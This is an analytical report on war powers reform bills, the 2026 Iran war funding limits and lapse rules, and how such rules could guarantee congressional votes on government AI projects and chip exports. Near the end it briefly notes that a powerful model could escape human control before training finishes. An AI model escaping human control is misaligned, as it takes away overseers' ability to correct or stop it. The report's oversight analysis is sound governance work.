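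The House Rules Committee held a hearing on war powers reform in March 2021. That July, Senators Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, Mike Lee, a Utah Republican, and Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, introduced the National Security Powers Act. Jim McGovern, who chaired the Rules Committee, introduced the House version in September. His cosponsors included Peter Meijer, a Michigan Republican, and Peter DeFazio, the Oregon Democrat who had complained about the hurried Yugoslavia debate in 1999.

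McGovern's draft, the *National Security Reforms and Accountability Act* (U.S. Congress, 2021), would repeal the central sections of the 1973 law, including sections 5(c) and 7. It would instead require the President to get authorization from Congress before sending forces into hostilities or a "serious risk" of them. He could act first only to repel a sudden attack, or a specific and immediate threat of one, on American territory, forces or citizens, and only if waiting for Congress would prevent an effective defense.

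A President who used that exception would have to inform Congress within 48 hours and ask for authorization within seven days, unless the action was already over. If Congress had not enacted an authorization within 20 days after the forces went in, he would have to withdraw them. He could take 10 more days if their safety required it, but only to get them out. The 20 days would start when the forces went in, so withholding a report would not delay the deadline.

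When the time limit expires, the bill bars spending on any operation that needs authorization and has not received it. Congress would not have to vote again for the ban to take effect. At the July press conference, Murphy described this as a way to "flip the script" (transcript by Rev, 2021), because under current law Congress has to withdraw funds from a war the President started.

The bill defines hostilities as any use of lethal or potentially lethal force by or against American forces, even if it is intermittent or remote. That would have settled some of the Senate's disputes about which resolutions qualify. The Gaza pier operation, which came under fire, and the American strikes on boats near Venezuela would probably both have counted. The bill also covers Americans who advise, assist or coordinate foreign forces that are fighting, which fits the help the United States gave the Saudi-led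 coalition in Yemen. Protect Democracy's *The Bipartisan and Bicameral Congressional Push to Rebalance National Security Powers* gives another example, the 2011 intervention in Libya, which President Obama continued past 60 days by arguing that it did not amount to hostilities.

The Senate bill has the same 20-day limit, an automatic funding cutoff and a similarly broad definition. Only the House bill would help Congress sue. It would let either chamber authorize a suit through a resolution with its own fast track, and a three-judge court would have to hear the case within 30 days of filing. The resolution Gregory Meeks announced in July 2026 to enforce the Iran vote has no fast track to guarantee it a vote.

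### A fast track that is slower than the deadline

McGovern's bill gives a fast track in both chambers to authorizations and to joint resolutions ordering a withdrawal. House members would gain a way to force action on a measure that can become law. The measure would automatically leave committee after 10 legislative days in the House or 10 session days in the Senate.

In the House, the chairman or the sponsor could then move to take up the measure, starting on the third legislative day. The House would debate the motion for 20 minutes and the measure for two hours. Opponents could table this motion, but they cannot table a discharge motion under the House's current order on war powers. In the Senate, the motion would not be debatable. Senators could debate the measure for at most 10 hours and could not offer amendments.

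The fast track can be too slow to pass an authorization before day 20, when the President's authority would end. If the House meets four days a week and the committee uses all its time, the sponsor has to wait about 22 calendar days before making a motion. A committee that opposes the operation could therefore end it by delaying the authorization. Leaders who want the operation to continue can move faster with a special rule, but members who want to authorize it against their leaders' wishes cannot count on the fast track.

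This may not trouble the sponsors, who want operations to end unless Congress approves them. But it means the bill does not guarantee a vote on approval before the deadline. It only provides that the President's authority ends if Congress does not vote by then.

### The proposals of 2026

The Iran war led members of Congress to introduce narrower bills, most of them about funding. In July, John Larson, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the No Funds for Illegal Wars Act, H.R. 9964. *To amend the War Powers Resolution* (U.S. Congress, 2026) would add one short section to the 1973 law, barring agencies from spending money to put forces into hostilities, or keep them there, "in contravention of the requirements of this joint resolution".

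The bill keeps the existing 60-day limit and adds a spending ban to enforce it. It still does not define hostilities, and it makes an exception for responding to an imminent attack on the United States or on any "ally or partner". An administration could probably justify many strikes under that exception.

Larson argued, in his office's *Larson Introduces Bill to Cut Off All Funding for Illegal Iran War* (2026), that Congress had already voted twice to end the war and now had to enforce the law. His bill might cut off funds once Congress adopts a concurrent resolution under section 5(c), since a President who ignores one arguably violates the law's requirements. But that would raise the *INS v. Chadha* problem again, because a concurrent resolution is never sent to the President to sign or veto, whereas starting the ban when the 60 days expire would avoid it.

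Other members proposed limits that apply only to Iran. *U.S. Rep. Kelly Morrison Cosponsors Bill to Block Iran War Funding* (2026), from Morrison's office, describes the No Funds for Iran War Act, which would prohibit spending on any military action against Iran. On December 1, Senators Tammy Duckworth of Illinois, Tim Kaine and Jeff Merkley announced an amendment to the government funding bill that would bar the use of Defense Department money for force against Iran until Congress authorizes it. The amendment makes exceptions for defense against an attack, intelligence work, evacuating Americans and support for allies outside operations.

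The amendment applies to any "use of force" and avoids the word "hostilities". Under its definition, every American military operation or activity counts as a use of force, and so does blockading a country by sea, according to *Duckworth, Kaine, Merkley Announce New Amendment to Cut Off Funding* (2026), from Senator Jeff Merkley's office. A ceasefire that left the blockade in place would not satisfy the amendment.

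| | Current law | McGovern's bill, 2021 | H.R. 9964, 2026 | Duckworth amendment, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Report on hostilities, or the date it was due | Forces enter hostilities or a serious risk of them | Violation of current law | Enactment |
| Definition of hostilities | None | Any use of lethal force by or against US forces | None | Covers any "use of force" against Iran instead |
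| Deadline | 60 days, plus 30 to withdraw | 20 days, plus 10 to withdraw | Same as current law | Immediate |
| Funding cutoff | None | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic, Defense Department only |
| Fast track for approval | Both chambers, if introduced within 30 days of the report | Both chambers | Same as current law | Current law's 30 days have passed |
| If Congress does not vote | President must stop, with no penalty | Authority and funding end | Funding ends | Funding ends |

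Tom Barrett, one of the Republicans who had voted to end the Iran war, worked on the separate problem of authorizations that never expire. In June he submitted an amendment to the annual defense bill to the House Rules Committee. It would deny section 6's fast track to any authorization that lasts more than five years or doesn't specify how long it lasts. Since Congress has never fully used that fast track, the amendment would have little effect by itself. Barrett and Jared Golden had also proposed a constitutional amendment, *H. J. Res. 159*, on how long authorizations last (U.S. Congress, 2026). McGovern's bill would make every new authorization end within two years unless Congress renewed it.

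### What leaders gain by blocking a vote

Under section 7, House leaders who support an operation can delay a vote on ending it by suspending the fast track, stopping the count of days or postponing a roll call, and the operation continues in the meantime. Under a lapse rule, the President would lose his authority unless Congress authorized the operation, so the same leaders would have to bring up an authorization and win the vote in both chambers.

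A lapse rule would change the effect of a tied vote. In 1999 the House tied on authorizing the air campaign against Yugoslavia, and the bombing continued. Under a lapse rule, the tie would have ended it. In May 2026 a tie defeated a resolution to end the Iran war, so the war continued. If the House had instead tied on authorizing the war under a lapse rule, the President's authority to fight it would have ended.

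The lapse rule also changes the number of votes each side needs. Congress now needs two-thirds of both chambers to end a war by law if the President vetoes the bill. Protect Democracy counts nine attempts in 2019 and 2020 to overrule the President on war powers, arms sales and emergencies, and he vetoed all of them. Under McGovern's bill, a President who wanted to continue a war would need a majority in each chamber to approve it, and he could then sign the measure himself.

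Even so, Republican leaders might well have passed an authorization, since on March 20, twenty days after the first strikes on Iran, their party was still defeating withdrawal resolutions mostly on party lines. Members would then have voted openly for the war, under an authorization that named the enemy, stated the mission and set an expiry date, which is much more than they did. But once Congress had approved the war, inaction would again have let the President continue it, for as long as two years.

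House leaders would also have much less reason to suspend the fast track. McGovern's bill acknowledges, as such laws often do, that either chamber can change the procedure at any time. But if the House suspended the fast track for authorizing an operation, it would help end that operation. The House also could not extend the 20-day deadline by adopting a rule that certain days do not count, because the deadline binds the President and only a new law can change it.

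Under these bills, blocking a vote would help the opponents of a military operation instead of its supporters. House leaders who oppose an operation could end it by refusing to schedule a vote on an authorization that most members support. Opponents in the Senate would first have to remove the fast track, but then 41 senators could filibuster the authorization until the President's authority expired.

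### Base closures: when silence means approval

Congress has sometimes chosen the opposite default, letting a plan take effect unless lawmakers block it. Under the Defense Base Closure and Realignment Act of 1990, an independent commission drew up a list of military bases to close, and the President could accept or reject it as a whole. If he accepted it, the closures went ahead unless Congress enacted a joint resolution of disapproval, normally within 45 days. The law included a fast track for that resolution.

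Congress never enacted a resolution disapproving a list of base closures. In 2005, the House rejected one, 324–85. Most members thought the military had too many bases, but nearly all of them would fight to keep the ones in their own districts. If each list had needed approval, members with a threatened base could have delayed or amended it until it failed. Congress therefore wrote the law so that the closures would go ahead unless it enacted a disapproval.

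| Procedure | If Congress does nothing | Who gains from delay |
|---|---|---|
| Section 7, on withdrawing forces | The operation continues | Supporters of the operation |
| Base-closure law | The bases close | Supporters of the closures |
| Lapse rule on military operations | The authority to continue ends | Opponents of the operation |

Section 7 and the base-closure law have very different purposes, but both let the executive branch proceed unless Congress stops it. That default suited base closures because Congress wanted to protect a decision from its own members, but it is a poor fit for war powers if the aim is to make the President obtain Congress's consent.

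### A President who carries on anyway

A lapse rule helps only if the executive branch treats the deadline as binding, and the record of the 60-day limit is discouraging. Presidents of both parties have usually avoided conceding that hostilities have begun. In 2026, however, the Trump administration sent Congress a report at the 60-day mark acknowledging that hostilities with Iran had begun on February 28, according to Brookings' *The Iran War and the War Powers Resolution* (2026), a summary of a May 29 discussion for congressional staff.

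The administration then argued that the hostilities had ended with the ceasefire of April 7, well within the 60 days. Tess Bridgeman, a former National Security Council lawyer, said that the 60-day clock had never stopped, because the two sides were still exchanging fire and the United States was blockading Iran. Brian Finucane, formerly of the State Department, pointed out that the Supreme Court had treated a blockade as an act of war during the Civil War.

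Bridgeman and Finucane wrote in Just Security that when the bombing resumed in July, the administration seemed to treat it as a new war with a new 60-day clock. They call this "salami-slicing" and note that administrations of both parties have done it. A second clock, counted from the President's notice of July 10, would have run out on September 8. In August Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026) published a resolution finding that the President had neither stopped after the first 60 days nor sought the 30-day extension.

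McGovern's definitions would make the ceasefire argument harder to make. The clock in his bill also covers a "serious risk" of hostilities, meaning a substantial possibility that American forces will become engaged, and a blockade during a shaky truce surely qualifies. The bill is less clear on whether a President could restart the clock by splitting one war into several operations. It requires separate authorization for an expansion to a new country or enemy, but has no express rule for a war that stops and resumes against the same enemy. Sponsors who revise the bill after Iran would do well to add one.

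The sponsors rely mainly on the funding cutoff to stop a President who ignores the deadline. Bridgeman and Finucane point to the Antideficiency Act, which makes it illegal for officials to spend money that Congress has not provided. A spending ban therefore applies to the people who sign contracts and order munitions, who may be more cautious than the President. Such a ban ended the bombing of Cambodia on August 15, 1973, the day it took effect. President Nixon had vetoed an earlier ban on funds for the bombing that summer, but he accepted this one, which covered combat in Cambodia, Laos and Vietnam, because the government needed the rest of the bill.

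Still, the President's own lawyers would be the first to decide whether an operation falls under the ban, and they could call a strike defensive, as they do now. The Justice Department, which would have to prosecute any official who broke the law, also answers to the President. A cutoff that names the countries it covers, as the 1973 ban did, leaves less to interpret than a general rule about unauthorized hostilities.

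### Should inaction end an operation?

In his 1973 veto message, Nixon objected that the 60-day limit would end a President's powers without Congress taking any action. He thought Congress should have to vote if it wanted to stop him. His argument has practical force. An enemy could hold out until the deadline, and troops might have to withdraw because the two chambers disagreed about wording or a committee chairman held up the measure over an unrelated dispute.

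Supporters of the bills reply that the Constitution gives Congress the decision to go to war, so a President who has not obtained its consent should have to stop the fighting. They also doubt that Congress would fail to act in a real emergency. It declared war on Japan the day after Pearl Harbor and authorized force three days after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Bridgeman and Finucane examined nearly 40 presidential reports of hostilities whose stated purpose was to answer a threat, protect Americans or rescue them. In 30 of them, the operation ended within two days. They think even 20 days may be too long and that less than a week would be enough.

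Those figures support a short deadline for rescues and self-defense, which the bills' exception covers. They don't resolve the harder case, in which the House neither authorizes an operation nor votes to end it. This happened with the air campaign in Yugoslavia, when the House failed to authorize the campaign and, on the same day, voted two to one against ending it. A lapse rule would have ended the operation anyway.

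In 1999, members could vote against every option because none of the votes changed anything. They might have voted differently if a tie had meant grounding the planes. It seems right to make them choose, but a rule that ends the President's authority unless Congress approves it can produce a result that a majority did not want. Its supporters should admit this drawback.

### Where the bills stand

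Both 2021 bills died in committee, according to LegiScan's *US SB2391* (2021) and *US HB5410* (2021). McGovern reintroduced his bill in July 2023 with Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Bipartisan effort to claw back war powers from White House launched today* (2023). It did not become law either. Larson's bill is before the Foreign Affairs and Armed Services Committees, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 9964* (2026), and will expire when this Congress ends in early January.

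The Duckworth amendment has a better legislative vehicle, a funding bill that the government needs by December 11. But like every proposal for a lapse rule, it must pass under the existing default, in which the war continues if Congress does nothing. Democrats won control of both chambers in November, but in *Congress's Options for Ending the Iran War*, Anderson (2026) expects them to fall short of the votes to break a filibuster alone, and far short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. He thinks they will have to wait for legislation that the President wants badly enough to sign.

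The speakers at the Brookings session in May were also skeptical that a full overhaul could pass soon. They suggested adding pieces of it, such as a shorter deadline or a definition of hostilities, to the annual defense bill. Bridgeman proposed leaving Iran out of the text, or delaying the date when the changes take effect. If a limit began after the next presidential election, members of both parties would vote on it before they knew which party's President it would bind.

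## Guaranteeing a vote on government decisions about AI

Congress could attach a lapse rule to any executive decision it wants to vote on, including decisions about artificial intelligence. The government already decides which AI chips American companies can sell to China, and it may one day secretly run its own advanced AI project. Several bills and proposals from 2025 and 2026 would give Congress a role in such decisions, but none of those described here guarantees a vote in both chambers.

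### Measures that mostly require reports

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons normally requires senior officials to approve a weapon before formal development and again before use. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive these reviews to meet an urgent military need. Under the annual defense law for 2026, the department must notify the congressional defense committees within 30 days of a waiver, as Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold explain in *The NDAA* (2026). The notice must include the reason for the waiver, a description of the weapon and an estimate of how long the waiver will last. Congress does not vote on the waiver, and troops could be using the weapon before the notice arrives.

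The same law required the Pentagon to set up a committee of senior officials on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds human abilities in every kind of thinking. The committee's report to Congress is due on January 31, 2027. The deadline for creating the committee was April 1, 2026, but at the end of June, Basumallik and colleagues could find no public record of whether it existed. The law did not require the Pentagon to announce the committee.

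The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the next defense bill would require autonomous weapons to let human operators supervise them and step in, and it would ban AI from any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, according to Liang (2026) in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. But these are general rules, and Congress would not vote on individual weapons. A draft House amendment from June (U.S. Congress, 2026) would let the Secretary of Defense waive a similar rule when facing an imminent threat, with notice to Congress within five days.

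The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), introduced by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, also relies mainly on reports. It would create a testing program in the Department of Energy for AI systems trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers could not release such a system without joining the program, and violators would pay at least $1 million a day. The Secretary of Energy would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days and update it every year.

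The program would also draw up options for managing superintelligence, "including potential nationalization". The bill provides no vote on those options, although nationalizing an AI company would probably need new legislation anyway. It does require Congress to approve a much smaller change. The Secretary could replace the 10^26 threshold with another definition only after Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it. The bill sets no deadline for that vote, so if Congress ignored the proposal, the old threshold would stay.

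### Measures that involve a vote

The AI OVERWATCH Act comes closest to guaranteeing a vote. Brian Mast, the Foreign Affairs chairman who opposed the Iran resolutions, introduced it in December 2025. The bill as introduced (U.S. Congress, 2025) would require the Commerce Department to give two congressional committees 30 days' notice before licensing exports of advanced AI chips to China, Russia and several other countries. The department could not issue the license if Congress enacted a joint resolution against it within those 30 days.

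In the Senate, the resolution would follow the 1976 arms export procedure, which the 1983 war powers procedure also uses. A senator could therefore move to discharge the committee after 10 days. In the House, a motion to take up the resolution would be privileged only "after it has been reported by the appropriate committee", so a committee could block the resolution by not reporting it. The trade committees left the same gap in their bills in 1997–98. Mast would presumably not use this gap against his own policy, but a later chairman might.

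The 30-day period is also short, because the President has 10 days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto a measure, and Congress would have to override a veto before the period ended. The bill copies the system for arms sales, under which members have introduced about 300 resolutions of disapproval without blocking a sale, according to Khawam's *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (2026). He thinks the more important oversight of arms sales happens earlier, when the State Department consults Congress informally and usually waits if the chairman or senior minority member of a responsible committee objects. That gives a few committee leaders real influence, but other members still have no vote.

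Mast's committee approved a revised version, 42–2, in January 2026. It extended the notice to 60 days during the summer recess and banned exports of the most advanced chips outright. Senators Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a companion bill in April, according to the advocacy group FDD Action (2026). By July Banks had gotten it into the Senate's defense bill for 2027, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). On December 3 the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee signaled support for a group of bills restricting chip sales to China, which members of his committee want in the final defense bill (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). But an earlier chip bill passed the Senate and was still dropped from the final defense bill, after lobbying by the White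 House and the chipmaker Nvidia.

Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, proposed the opposite default in the *No Advanced Chips for the CCP Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025). With a few exceptions, such as humanitarian exports, no advanced AI chip could go to China unless the Secretary of Commerce approved the export and Congress then enacted a joint resolution approving it. The bill has no fast track or deadline for the vote. If leaders never scheduled one, the export would remain illegal.

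O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, applies the same default to the government's own use of AI. Congress would list high-risk areas, such as criminal investigations and domestic intelligence, and ban AI there until it had approved a specific deployment by ordinary legislation. He argues that Congress cannot foresee every design choice well enough to write rules in advance, but can judge a particular system, much as senators judge a nominee. He also worries that AI could replace officials who might refuse an unlawful order. O'Keefe admits that a gridlocked Congress could leave the government less able to do its work. A fast track, which his proposal does not include, would address part of that problem.

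*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers a government that has taken direct control of AGI development. It recommends that Congress create a board of technical experts with legal power to approve or reject decisions such as training a new model. Members of Congress would not vote on those decisions themselves.

| Measure | Role of Congress | If Congress does nothing |
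|---|---|---|
| Defense law for 2026, on autonomous weapons | Receives notice of waivers | The waiver stands |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Receives yearly plans; must approve a new definition | The old definition stays |
| AI OVERWATCH Act, as introduced | Can block a chip export; full fast track only in the Senate | The export can go ahead |
| No Advanced Chips for the CCP Act | Must approve each export; no fast track | The export stays illegal |
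| O'Keefe's proposal | Must approve each deployment; no fast track | The deployment stays illegal |
| Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal | Creates a board with binding powers | The project has no such board |

The bills and proposals that require Congress's approval let congressional leaders decide when to hold the vote, while the one with a fast track lets the export proceed if Congress does not act. A law could combine a fast track with a requirement for approval.

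### A model procedure

The following procedure is a hypothetical example written for this reference, not a bill before Congress. Suppose Congress has passed a law on government AI projects, and the President then signs an order starting a classified one. The law requires a ratification vote, in which Congress approves or rejects a decision the executive branch has already made.

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
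| 0 | The President signs the order and sends it to Congress |
| 1 | Members introduce an approval resolution in each chamber, using a text fixed by the law |
| 15 | Any committee that has not reported the resolution loses it automatically |
| 18 | Last day for each chamber to vote on passage |
| 60 | The project's authority and funding end unless the approval has become law |

The approval is a joint resolution, so it goes to the President for signature. Any member can introduce it. Its text is one sentence approving the project described in the order of a given date, and members cannot amend it, table it or send it back to committee. No vote is needed to take it up. At a set hour on day 18, the presiding officer must call the vote on passage. The second chamber votes on the resolution that the first has passed, so both approve the same measure. An approval lasts two years, the limit that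 Jim McGovern's 2021 war powers bill would have set.

O'Keefe wants Congress to negotiate over a deployment and attach conditions, such as who may operate the system. A yes-or-no vote on a fixed text doesn't allow that, so the negotiation would have to happen before day 0, as it does with arms sales. The President would have a reason to negotiate because he would need a majority in each chamber within weeks.

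### How the model fares against each blocking move

| Blocking move | Clause that answers it | What no clause can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Switch-off provision | Lapse on day 60 | The chamber cancels its own vote |
| Uncounted days | Lapse date set by law | The chamber misses days 15 and 18 |
| Dispute over the trigger | The signed order starts the clock | The President never sends an order |
| Added amendment | Fixed text and a ban on amendments | Congress approves the project in another law |
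| Postponed vote | Set hour on day 18 | The chamber changes the hour |
| Veto | Approval needed to continue | The President vetoes a later bill to end an approved project |

A switch-off provision is a clause in a House rule that suspends a fast track, like the one in the 2018 farm bill rule. The model cannot prevent the House from adopting one. But as under the war powers bills, suspending the vote would leave the project without authority on day 60, so leaders who supported the project would want the vote to take place.

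Leaders who opposed the project could still use the suspension against it. They would need a majority for the special rule, but they could put the suspension in the rule for another bill, as House leaders did with the farm bill, and win a majority even if many members disliked that clause. A project with majority support could then end without a vote, and an ordinary discharge petition would be too slow to save it. The law could require a separate House vote on any suspension, which would at least expose the tactic, but the House could waive that requirement too.

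The day-count provisions of 2025 would have a similar effect. The House could decide that no day counts toward the committee's 15, but it could not move day 60, which binds the executive branch. The existing rule on recesses covers only section 7 of the War Powers Resolution, so it would not affect the model unless the House amended the rule.

A resolution would qualify for a guaranteed vote if it used the prescribed text and named an order that the President had sent. Senators could not easily repeat their argument over Venezuela, because nobody would have to interpret a word like "hostilities". The law would also need to say that a new order for substantially the same project does not restart the clock, since the administration appeared to claim a second 60 days when the bombing of Iran resumed.

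The ban on amendments addresses what happened to the 2019 Yemen resolution, which lost its fast track after the House added language on anti-Semitism. Under the model, a member could object to such an addition without arguing against its content. However, Congress can always approve a project in another law, such as in one line of a bill to keep the government open. A later law prevails over an earlier one, so the model cannot guarantee a separate vote on the project.

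In May 2026 House leaders postponed the Iran vote for almost two weeks. The model would exempt the day-18 vote from the House rule that allows such postponements. The House could override the exemption, but a two-week delay would matter less because the lapse comes 42 days after the last day for the vote.

The model handles the veto better than it handles other moves. A President who wants the project will sign the approval, because vetoing it would end the project. Once Congress has approved the project, however, ending it early would take a new law, which the President could veto. The approval therefore expires after two years.

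None of these clauses helps if officials carry on after day 60. O'Keefe proposes civil and criminal penalties for federal employees who willfully break his ban and for companies that willfully help them. The penalties for companies may matter more, because a government AI project would probably depend on private suppliers of chips, computing or models. A supplier's lawyers would have good reason to ask whether Congress had approved the project.

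### Why suspending the vote should not end the project at once

A drafter might want to punish a suspension directly, with a clause ending the project's authority as soon as either chamber suspends the procedure. If the House suspended it on day 10, the officials running the project would lose their legal authority that day because of a House resolution that never went to the Senate or the President. This looks a lot like what the House did to Jagdish Rai Chadha in 1975, when its vote alone changed his legal position.

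One defense of the clause is that the law containing it would itself have passed both chambers and gone to the President, and that the House would only be regulating its own business, which *INS v. Chadha* allows. The first argument is weak, because the immigration law in *Chadha* had also been properly enacted. The second is better, but Chief Justice Burger looked at how the House's action affected people outside Congress, and here that effect would be large and immediate, so a court could rule either way.

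A fixed lapse date avoids the problem because the original law would end the project's authority on day 60, and no later vote by one chamber would shorten it. If the House refused to vote, it would be using the power either chamber has to block any bill, including one to renew an expiring law.

For the same reason, a defeat on day 18 could not end the project immediately. The project would remain lawful for another 42 days, during which the President could seek a second vote. Anyone who finds that too long should set an earlier lapse date, perhaps day 30, rather than tie the date to the vote's result.

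The lapse must also cover every power the project relies on. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that a President might try to centralize AI development under the Defense Production Act, which lets him compel companies to accept defense contracts, although lawyers dispute its scope. If the lapse covered only the new order, he might continue the project under that Act. Congress can limit powers it granted by statute, so it has a stronger legal position here than when a President claims constitutional authority for a war.

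### What should start the clock

The model's first trigger is a signed order, which is easy to verify. But a President could avoid the vote by expanding an existing program without signing anything, much as presidents have avoided sending the reports that start the War Powers Resolution's 60-day clock. The law therefore needs a second trigger based on what the project does.

Computing power is probably the easiest to measure. The AI Risk Evaluation Act sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, the same figure as President Biden's 2023 order on AI. But as training methods improve, developers can build a more capable system with the same amount of computing, so a fixed threshold misses more and more of the systems it was meant to cover. Hastings-Woodhouse prefers "effective compute", which accounts for better algorithms. In 2025 she reported that OpenAI's safety framework called for new tests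 each time effective compute doubled, while Anthropic waited for a fourfold increase and Google DeepMind for a sixfold one. Effective compute is a better guide to capability, but it is an estimate, and officials who wanted to avoid a vote could dispute it.

A trigger based on dangerous capabilities would be closer to what Congress cares about, but it could lead to the same arguments over meaning as "hostilities". Hastings-Woodhouse found that xAI had named the tests it would use to track dangerous capabilities but not the scores that would require a response. A law that left out the scores would let whoever read the results decide whether the trigger had been met. The law would need to name the test and the score, and someone outside the project would have to run the test.

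O'Keefe would require approval to deploy an AI system but not to develop or test one, since agencies need to know how a system performs before they can propose using it. Hastings-Woodhouse argues that serious risks can arise before deployment, because someone could steal a model that only its developers use, or a powerful model could escape human control before its training is complete. O'Keefe, by contrast, is worried about government misuse, such as using AI to pick out political opponents, which a government cannot do until it deploys the system.

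Counting users would be a poor substitute. The defense law for 2026 requires the Pentagon to assess its "major" AI systems. The law defines these as systems with at least 500 users a year and excludes those used only for research and testing. As Basumallik and colleagues point out, some of the most powerful systems may have only a few users.

A compute threshold seems the best backup to the signed order for a secret government project. An inspector general could certify that the project had crossed the threshold, and the certificate would start the countdown to a vote. This would not work if the project were also hidden from the inspector general.

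### Voting on a classified project

Members can vote in public on a project whose details are secret. The notices on autonomous weapons already use the right format, which is an unclassified statement with a classified annex if necessary. The approval resolution could identify the order by its date and leave everything else to the annex. The Constitution also lets each chamber keep parts of its journal secret, so members could debate in closed session and then hold a public roll call.

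Making sure members of Congress understand what they are voting on is harder than guaranteeing them a vote. O'Keefe proposes an AI research office that belongs to Congress, with separate staff for each party and some shared nonpartisan staff. Employees with security clearances would assess classified proposals on secure computers, and members could try out prototypes. The office would take time to build, so Congress would have to set it up before the first order arrived.

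Secrecy can also be a reason for delay, as the classified briefing on Yemen was in December 2018. The model procedure could require briefings for all members by day 15. If the administration withheld information, it would risk losing the vote and therefore the project.

The public would have less information to judge members by than it does after a vote on a war. A member who voted to approve the project could not fully explain why, and critics could not check the explanation. A recorded vote would still show who was responsible if the project later went wrong.

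The model fails if the project's existence must be secret, since introducing the resolution would reveal it. Private approval by the intelligence committees could not replace the vote, because under *Chadha* neither a committee nor a single chamber can extend or end the project's legal authority. Congress would have to let the public know that the project exists or go without such a vote.

### Decisions that are over before day 60

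The Venezuela raid was over within hours, and some AI decisions could also be finished or irreversible long before Congress voted. Ending an exporter's license does not bring back chips that have already arrived in China. If a project finishes training a dangerous model on day 40, the lapse on day 60 stops further work, but the model still exists.

The law could deal with this by separating preparation from the steps that are hard to undo. From day 0 the government could hire staff, sign contracts and build data centers. It could not start a training run above the compute threshold, or give a model wider access to other systems, until Congress had approved the project. Krishnamoorthi's bill likewise requires advance approval for chips, and Hastings-Woodhouse would send similar decisions to her board. The lapse on day 60 would apply only to the preparation.

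This would make delays in Congress more consequential. Under the model, a large training run could usually start no earlier than about day 18, and it might never start if leaders who opposed the project blocked the vote. An administration that believed it was racing China would ask for an emergency exception. McGovern's war powers bill has one for sudden attacks, but starting to train an AI model is unlikely to help the government repel an attack.

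The law would also have to cover a project that lapses after producing a dangerous model. The War Powers Resolution allows up to 30 more days to withdraw troops safely, and officials would similarly need money and authority to guard or delete the model. If the funding ban also stopped the guards' pay, the model could become easier to steal.

Even under the model, Congress could take 18 days to vote, so the project's own staff or a board like the one Hastings-Woodhouse proposes would need the power to halt the work immediately in an emergency. She suggests copying a system that the government set up in 1959 for urgent intelligence warnings. In its first year, that system cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.
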